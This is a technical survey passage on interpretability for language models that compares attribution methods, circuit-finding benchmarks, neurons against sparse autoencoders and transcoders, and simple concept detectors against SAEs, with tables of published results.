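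When applied to a network's internal components, "integrated gradients" can refer to several calculations. Arora and colleagues describe a version called conductance, which moves the model's input along the path and, at each step, multiplies the component's gradient by the change in its activation. A simpler version averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the activation's total change, which can give a different answer if most of the change happens in a few steps. Another version keeps the input fixed and moves the component's activation directly from one value to the other. A researcher who reports beating integrated gradients therefore needs to specify the version and the number of steps.

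## Do costlier attribution methods beat input times gradient?

Integrated gradients with 100 steps takes about a hundred times as much computation as input times gradient. The extra computation is justified only if it ranks the words or components better. Researchers mainly check this by deleting or keeping the top-ranked words and seeing what happens to the output, or by building a task where they already know which part of the input matters.

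### Deletion and keep-only tests

Suppose a model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the sentence "The plot was thin but the acting was superb". One attribution method ranks "superb" first and another ranks "acting" first. A deletion test removes each method's top word, then its top two, and so on, recording the probability each time. If removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.5 and removing "acting" lowers it only to 0.85, the first method has done better so far. In a keep-only test, which removes everything except the top words, a good ranking should preserve the prediction.

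Both tests have the same problem as zeroing a component. The damaged text is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem for image classifiers with a procedure called remove-and-retrain. They blanked out the pixels that a method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy it lost. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. But the retrained network isn't the one the researcher wanted to explain, and retraining a large language model for every ranking would take far too much compute.

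A random ranking shows how much damage deletion causes by itself, though it doesn't make the inputs any more natural. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, zeroed the top-ranked words in factual prompts and measured how much of the right answer's probability remained in Llama-3.1-8B. The average was 12.6% for input times gradient and 14.2% for a random ranking. On film reviews the figures were 82.7% and 84.4%. Input times gradient barely beat chance on either task, but without the random ranking a reader would probably conclude that it works well on facts and badly on reviews.

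### Integrated gradients ahead in twelve comparisons

Jantsch and colleagues then combined the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the keep-only score, so higher is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
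| Target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

A random ranking scored 8.6 on the factual prompts, so a method that scores 8 there does no better than random. We might expect a random ranking to score zero, since keeping a random half of the words is the same as deleting the other half.

The researchers tested six models on one to three datasets each, for a total of 12 comparisons. Integrated gradients beat input times gradient in all 12. Input times gradient fell below the random ranking in four comparisons, and integrated gradients did so in one.

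Target propagation also did better than integrated gradients in all 12. It starts from the output direction that favours the target word and carries it backwards through the network. Where the network multiplies two activations, it splits the credit between them, much as RelP does. Unlike RelP, it also gives credit for changing where an attention head attends. The method gave the best results with one forward and one backward pass, about as many as input times gradient needs. These results call for some caution because the researchers were testing their own method and ran each experiment only once. A ranking by average attention weight, which needs no backward pass, also came close on reading comprehension, with 72.4.

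### A test that hardly separates them

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) got a much less favourable result for integrated gradients. They timed each method on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Input times gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. Value zeroing, which zeroes the representation of each word in turn and reruns the model, took 45.2 seconds.

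Their main test deletes words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. In the keep-only version, a word with a score of 0.8 survives 80% of the time. In the removal version, it survives 20% of the time. If $D$ is the distance between the model's output probabilities on the full text and on the damaged text, and $D_0$ is the distance when every word is zeroed, the two scores are

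$$\text{keep} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{remove} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. An earlier version of this test had a serious flaw. It favored methods that give every word a high score, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore got 0.132 on the keep-only test, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.086 for input times gradient.

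Huang and Chan fixed this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, four words with scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 would keep 1.3 words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which keep two words, or half the text. The researchers repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and took the area under the curve. These are the averages over five datasets:

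| Model | Test | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Keep | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Llama 8B | Remove | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | Keep | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B | Remove | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Llama 70B | Keep | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.510 |
| Llama 70B | Remove | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.377 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores on the keep-only test, and the gap between them is tiny. On the removal test, neither beat random scores in Mistral or in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The keep-only results suggest that the removal test is bad at detecting what these methods find, so failing it doesn't show that they are useless.

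Results from a single dataset can also be misleading. On film reviews with the 70B model, input times gradient scored 0.698 on the keep-only test, below the random score of 0.707, while integrated gradients scored 0.745. Integrated gradients also did better on the other sentiment dataset, but input times gradient did better on the remaining three, which covered question answering and open-ended writing.

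Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests, and their results conflict with those of Jantsch and colleagues. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B and the same collection of film reviews, but Jantsch and colleagues found integrated gradients well ahead. In Huang and Chan's deletion test, which counted how often the predicted label flipped, integrated gradients scored 0.169, behind both input times gradient (0.193) and a random ranking (0.177). There are several possible reasons. Counting flips ignores changes in probability that don't change the label. Jantsch and colleagues used only reviews of 200 to 500 characters, while Huang and Chan included much longer ones. Sixteen steps is also fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed for an accurate integral, so more steps might have improved the score. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time, so the disagreement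 is unresolved.

### Planting the answer

Deletion tests don't provide a known correct attribution to compare a method against. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, created one by including a single decisive example in a prompt. In one task, the model sees that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. Another example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to turn "i" into "iii". An attribution method passes if it gives the decisive example the highest total score, which a random guess would do 10% of the time with ten examples. A more lenient version only requires the decisive example to be in the top two.

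The researchers ran six such tasks on six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on the tasks, and they used only prompts that the models answered correctly. Of the gradient methods, the simplest, which takes the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding, tended to do best, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. Every method had trouble with some tasks, and the gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

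Ye and colleagues suggest that the length of an embedding mostly reflects general facts about a word, such as its frequency, so multiplying by it adds nothing useful here. They suspect the problem with integrated gradients is the path it follows from an empty prompt to the real one. Halfway along, the examples may no longer define the same task, so the gradients there may not apply to the original one.

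However, the researchers used integrated gradients to explain only the probability of the right answer, while they used the other methods to explain the difference between that probability and the probability of the answer under the rival rule. The decisive example matters because it separates the two answers, so this probably put integrated gradients at a disadvantage.

A model can also get the right answer without relying on the example planted as decisive. Deleting each example in turn should always identify the decisive one, but for Gemma-2-2B it did so only 50% to 92% of the time on the five tasks with a hidden rule. When the researchers removed the decisive example, the model favored one rule by default. In one task, it was right 98% of the time when that rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the other was. When the default is correct, the model doesn't need the decisive example,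 so a low attribution score for that example may be accurate.

### Explaining a model's mistakes

Most of these tests use short prompts with clear answers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 60 failures from benchmarks for coding, mathematics, instruction following and long tool-use tasks. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then attributed the model's preference for the wrong token to the input tokens. They then masked the top-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

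AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, needed 1.7 masked tokens on average, compared with 2.0 for an older version and 3.7 for the plain gradient, which also failed completely in about two of the 60 cases. AttnLRP takes only one backward pass, so this is another case where a better backward rule helped without many more passes. But the researchers didn't test input times gradient or a random ranking, so we don't know how many tokens either would have needed.

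The words a person would consider relevant to a model's mistake aren't necessarily the ones that caused it. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas, and the model writes a comma anyway. AttnLRP highlights "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient is less faithful, but the Shakespearean style may well have pushed the model towards a comma.

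### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The most widely used comparison for components inside the network is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Its circuit track has four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested on the tasks where this is practical.

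A method scores every connection (edge) or every component (node). The benchmark then builds ten circuits from the top of that ranking, with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the scores for the right answer and the contrasting one, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

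where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. The benchmark plots $f$ against circuit size and reports two areas. One is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that favour the right answer as strongly as possible. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so lower is better.

The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. There the score is an AUROC for separating the circuit's edges from the rest. The table gives each method's distance from the model, averaged over the 11 combinations of model and task, and its AUROC on the planted circuit:

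| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, edges | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, edges | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Attribution patching is input times gradient applied to the difference between two prompts. For edges, it did almost as well as integrated gradients over inputs with five steps. The more compute-intensive method was better in six of the 11 combinations, equal in three and worse in two. Integrated gradients over activations, which repeats its steps for every layer, brought no improvement on average except on the planted circuit. Integrated gradients helped more for nodes.

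Full activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly, but it was too slow to run on the two larger models, Gemma and Llama. It was the best method on GPT-2 (0.02) but poor on Qwen (0.49 and 0.56), and its AUROC on the planted circuit was only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples because it was so slow. Even exact measurements of single edges also may not predict the effect of removing many together.

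### What the benchmark's scores can hide

The average distances for edges look excellent, but they depend very little on small circuits. The benchmark measures area on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score. If a ranking's circuits recovered nothing up to 5% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 10% onwards, its distance would be about 0.07, the same as the best average in the table. A ranking that recovered nothing until the circuit included more than half of the model would score 0.75, which is about what random scores got.

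Later entries improved on the original methods partly by using the same kind of scores more carefully. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resampled the examples to find edges with consistent scores, favoured edges with strong positive scores, and optimised the circuit as a whole instead of selecting edges one at a time, as is usual. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers the competition they entered, reports that the most effective strategies for finding circuits were combining several methods and filtering out unstable components. Arora and colleagues, who had used RelP to trace circuits of neurons, also tried it on the benchmark and found that it worked well for edges between larger parts of the network.

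*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) was the top entry in September 2026, far ahead of the rest. It learns a score for each component by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, partly replaces the components that rank too low to be included, and adjusts the scores to keep the right answer likely. The first gradient is a form of input times gradient, and the average result of one step is a form of integrated gradients. As training continues, the gradients also reflect what the method has already removed.

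Their method scored 5.6 on the area under the curve, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score 1. The higher score means the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. Such circuits are useful for finding what supports an answer, but they describe the model's overall behavior poorly.

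The paper itself points out both problems with the metric. It also proposes a measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only how often the circuit prefers the right answer. On that measure, the paper's standard method was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients, so its large lead on the leaderboard depends on the metric.

### Which tasks need more than input times gradient?

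Attribution patching is usually enough for ranking a circuit's edges on tasks like those in the benchmark. The remaining compute may be better used to run more examples or to check the top edges with real patching.

Attribution patching is less reliable for individual heads and neurons. Jantsch and colleagues ranked these in the same six models, on factual prompts and on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Target propagation beat attribution patching in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in GPT-2 Large, the only one of the six without gated layers, which fits the idea that products cause much of the error. In seven of the 12, attribution patching even lost to ranking attention heads by activation size, which needs no gradient.

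The same experiment shows why a deletion test alone isn't enough for components. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, deleting components in the order given by the plain gradient left an average of 0.3% of the right answer's probability, close to the 0.0% for attribution patching and far below the 19.8% for a random order. But when only the top components were kept, the plain gradient preserved 27.6%, practically the same as a random order, while attribution patching preserved 81.4%. A deletion test can't distinguish a good ranking from a poor one because almost any informed ranking soon removes a component the model needs.

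Input times gradient always needs a random ranking as a baseline when it is used on input words, because it fell below chance in a third of the comparisons by Jantsch and colleagues. If it doesn't beat the random ranking, a one-pass method with better backward rules is sensible to try before integrated gradients. For a short prompt, deleting each word in turn may be enough.

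## Do learned features beat plain neurons for tracing circuits?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark builds its circuits mostly from attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. These parts are so large that a researcher can know layer 12 matters and still know little about what it does. Researchers who want more detail can build circuits from neurons or from learned features. Neurons are already in the model, whereas learned features are the latents of a dictionary that someone has to train for every layer, so they are worth training only if they give better circuits than neurons.

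Besides SAEs, researchers use dictionaries called transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward (MLP) layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active latents out of many thousands. A researcher can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how one latent affects the next.

Researchers turned to dictionaries of learned features because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 OpenAI project found only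 about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

### Which numbers count as neurons?

Earlier circuit studies included neurons as a baseline, but Arora and colleagues argue that it was the wrong baseline because it treated the outputs of each feed-forward layer as its neurons. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, each with its own activation, and combines their contributions into 4,096 outputs. A single active neuron changes nearly all of these outputs, so a circuit may need thousands of them to capture what one neuron does. There is also little reason to expect any one output to have a meaning of its own. Neurons are better candidates because the layer applies its activation function to each one separately.

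Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four templates to make pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each template, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The output measure $m$ was the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one.

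They tested each circuit $C$ by replacing activations with their averages. Doing this everywhere outside the circuit gives its faithfulness, by the same formula as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Doing it only inside the circuit gives its completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full model, $N \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points and the fully ablated model has no preference. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 4.5 and the rest of the model gives 0.5, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. (This completeness has nothing to do with the property of attribution scores that has the same name.)

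Completeness detects circuits that leave out a backup component. In the toy network with nodes A and B, the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But B still produces the right answer when A is removed, so that circuit's completeness is 1, the worst possible score. The circuit with both nodes has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of feed-forward layer outputs at similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which took a tenth as many backward passes. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on the feed-forward layer outputs only slightly and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream, so the neurons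 caught up with the feed-forward SAEs.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the test allowed the leftover error to join the circuit as a node. This gave the SAEs one advantage, since neurons have no such error. The main finding also held when the researchers ranked nodes without paired sentences, and neuron activations gave similar results to SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models.

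A circuit of 200 neurons is still hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated Anthropic's transcoder case study. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The hand-picked groups make the circuit look tidier than it is, but the neurons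 did reveal the same intermediate steps as the transcoders.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and completeness but consist of parts that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore tested whether circuits are specific to a task and consistent across examples. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, completing a sentence with the right name, and school science questions.

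For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They then measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity** is how much more accuracy falls after ablating the circuit than after ablating random units of the same number and type, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
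- **The specificity gap** compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other five.

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose a model loses 90 points of accuracy on addition when its addition circuit is removed, and an average of 30 points when another task's circuit is removed. The gap is then 60 points. A gap near zero would mean that removing another task's circuit, such as the one for answering science questions, hurts addition about as much as removing the addition circuit.

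With integrated gradients, circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers had a median reuse of 88.6%, but their average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. Neuron circuits had a gap of 29.4 points, but their median reuse was 3.9%, so most of the neurons that mattered for one addition problem didn't matter for most others.

The choice of attribution method also had a large effect on which units were in a circuit. For circuits of heads and layers, those found by integrated gradients and RelP on the same task shared only 23% of their combined units, while those found by integrated gradients on two different tasks shared 56%.

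Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in one model, Gemma-2-2B. These are the averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The latents matched the neurons in specificity with a tenth as many units, and their necessity was similar. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Using SAEs with four times as many latents didn't improve reuse.

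Shared units can also miss the part of the mechanism that selects the answer. When the task was to complete a sentence with a name, ablating the 256 shared latents left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each sentence's own top latents divided the probability of the right name by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between sentences.

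### Why do the circuit sizes disagree?

Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits, while Li and Subramani found neuron circuits ten times larger than SAE circuits. Much of the difference may come from how Li and Subramani set circuit size. They kept the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons in the model, or about 24,000 per example, but only the top 10% of latents with a non-zero score, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The latent circuits were therefore 8 to 22 times smaller before the researchers compared any examples.

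The 226 latents did about as much damage as the 2,242 neurons, which is still informative, but a few hundred of those neurons may have done most of the damage. To find out which units give smaller circuits, we would need to compare equal numbers of neurons and latents, or shrink each circuit until it stopped working.

The two studies also placed their SAEs differently. Li and Subramani's SAEs read the residual stream, where removing one latent can cancel the effects of many earlier neurons. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, neurons most closely matched the SAEs on the feed-forward layers' outputs. The count of 226 also leaves out whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct, which was 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

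Finally, the studies tested circuits differently. Arora and colleagues ablated every neuron outside the circuit and checked whether the circuit could still do the task. Li and Subramani left the rest of the model running and removed only the components that many examples shared.

A third study, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head carrying most of the signal. The researchers tested sufficiency by copying the circuit's activations from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" and measuring how far the model's preference moved from "is" to "are". The circuit had to change the answer while the rest of the model worked normally, which is easier than doing the task with the model's other neurons fixed at their average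 activations. Pythia-1b is also a smaller model, so 18 and 200 aren't estimates of the same quantity.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. If neurons were the wrong units, we would expect a trained dictionary such as a transcoder to find something else.

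Checking this takes some care because a neuron in a gated layer reads two directions, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, and multiplies the results. It has a large positive activation when the input points along both, so its effective input direction is their sum, or their difference for large negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 for some transcoders) with those of the same neuron.

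This is a strict criterion. By the formula used earlier for random dictionaries, the closest of 20,480 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given latent.

They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for almost none of the latent activations in the early layers and more than half from the middle of the model onwards. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of activations rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Neuron features made up only 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary, but they fire far more often than other latents. In circuits, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders, but no more than a third in the early layers.

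Neuron features were also the most reproducible latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting point. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only about 22,000 reappeared, and about half of these were neuron features. That total is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 signed neurons.

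The researchers also compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, with that of the real layer. The similarity was about 0.3 with all latents, the same with only the neuron features, and 0.05 with only the other latents. This suggests that the transcoder matches the layer's local behaviour mostly through copied neurons.

The share of latents that match neurons depends partly on how the transcoder was trained, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. In TopK transcoders, the latents that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, much as Korznikov and colleagues suspected for SAEs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that ever fired moved a long way, including those that didn't match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions, the share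 that read roughly the same direction as a neuron (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

Transcoders find some things that single neurons miss. One test compared the best latent and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons' average AUROC was 0.988, but in the passage that activated each unit most, the latent fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the neuron almost never did. In another case, three neurons that each responded to several things were active on the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had latents for red alone that combined two to four neurons.

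### Giving neurons their best form

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing reported that neurons did worse than transcoders at both reconstructing a layer and replacing it. Arora and colleagues point out that this work kept the neurons with the largest activations and didn't report results for neurons selected by the same gradient-based method used to select latents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same poor result when they kept only the strongest neurons and set the rest to zero. They then trained a single linear map to correct the layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the neurons still reconstructed the layer less accurately. For Gemma 3 4B, the map has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 latents.

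We can say that a method beats a baseline only if we compare it with the baseline's best form. For neurons, this means using activations rather than layer outputs, treating positive and negative activations separately, keeping only the strongest (Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest about 64 per layer), and ranking neurons with the same attribution method as the latents. Getting any of these choices wrong can make neurons look much worse, and none of them requires training a dictionary.

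Whether learned features beat neurons can depend on which transcoders are tested. One family of transcoders did better than neurons at practical sizes, and another didn't, on a measure of how much of a circuit runs through the chosen units rather than through reconstruction errors. A researcher who tested only the weaker family could have concluded that transcoders never help.

### Are neurons readable after all?

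Even a small circuit is of limited use if we can't tell what its neurons do. Cammarata, who helped make the original case against neurons, now argues that most of them are readable. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat positive and negative activations separately, that roughly 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% aren't yet understood.

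These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it, and on what counts as a single function. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Consistent with this, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the test included weaker ones.

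Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, even though the two subjects seem unrelated. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

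They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text without training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle to tracing circuits than their meaning. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In its main test, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss.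 In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

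## Do simple detectors and prompts beat sparse autoencoders?

As well as using SAEs to trace circuits, researchers have proposed using them to detect whether a text contains a concept and to steer a model towards writing about one. Both tasks have simpler alternatives. We can train a small classifier on labelled examples to detect a concept, and we can ask a model to write about baseball if that's what we want. The simpler methods have done better than SAEs in most direct comparisons. SAEs have a better record at finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, but fewer studies have tested that.

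### Detecting 500 concepts

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, some with the concept and some without. The test texts also included hard negatives, which use a word associated with the concept in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about a river when the concept is banking.

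Difference-in-means turns labelled examples into a direction by subtracting one average from another. If $H^+$ is the set of token activations from texts with the concept and $H^-$ is the set from texts without it, the direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

A new text's score is the largest value of $w \cdot h$ among its tokens, so one clear mention of the concept is enough for a high score.

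The bag-of-words detector is a logistic regression on each text's word counts and doesn't use the model's activations. It can learn, for example, that "loan" and "deposit" are evidence that a text is about banking.

The researchers tested SAEs in two ways. The plain version used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. The supervised version used the labelled examples to find the latent that best separated the two kinds of text. These are the average AUROCs:

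| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a good detector, but it often wasn't the latent with the matching description. Automatic descriptions can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Wrong descriptions hurt only the plain SAE, because the other methods learn the concept from the example texts.

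### Why did word counts do so well?

The bag-of-words detector ranked 91.4% of pairs correctly without using the model's internals. Difference-in-means ranked 94.2% correctly, only about a third fewer errors than the bag-of-words detector. The supervised SAE performed almost the same as the bag-of-words detector.

This is probably because a language model wrote the texts. A model's paragraph about tennis will usually mention rackets, serves and courts, while a person might write "she broke back in the third" and mention none of them. Texts generated to contain a concept therefore tend to contain its most predictable vocabulary. The hard negatives only partly solve this, because a text about a river bank contains the word "bank" but probably not the words that accompany its financial sense, such as "loan" and "deposit".

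An AUROC of 0.94 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept rather than its vocabulary. It also doesn't show that the direction represents the vocabulary instead, since two detectors can agree on most texts for different reasons. Minimal pairs, which keep the words the same, would be a better test. Texts written by people would also be better, because word counts learned from 144 examples would probably do much worse on them.

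### A gradient baseline that ranked texts backwards

The AUROC of 0.246 for input times gradient is far below the 0.5 that guessing would give. A detector with no information can't do that badly on average over 500 concepts. This one had useful information but ranked the texts in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of

$$1 - 0.246 = 0.754$$

which is better than the plain SAE's 0.695. A researcher could have chosen the right sign from the training examples. Integrated gradients had less to gain, since reversing it gives only 0.574.

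According to the paper's appendix, the researchers computed the score by summing the absolute values of the gradient over all dimensions for each token, then taking the largest sum in the text. This measures how sensitive the output is to a token, regardless of whether the token raises or lowers the output. Despite its name, the score isn't input times gradient, because the description includes no multiplication by the activation.

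Saturation could explain why such a score is inverted, because the gradient would be smallest where the classifier assigns the concept the highest probability.

The comparison between SAEs and difference-in-means doesn't depend on the input-times-gradient baseline. But a reader who sees only the table might conclude that input times gradient is useless for detecting concepts, or that a new method with an AUROC of 0.7 greatly improves on it. A baseline that scores well below chance usually has a fault, which someone should find before comparing anything with it.

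### Steering a model towards a concept

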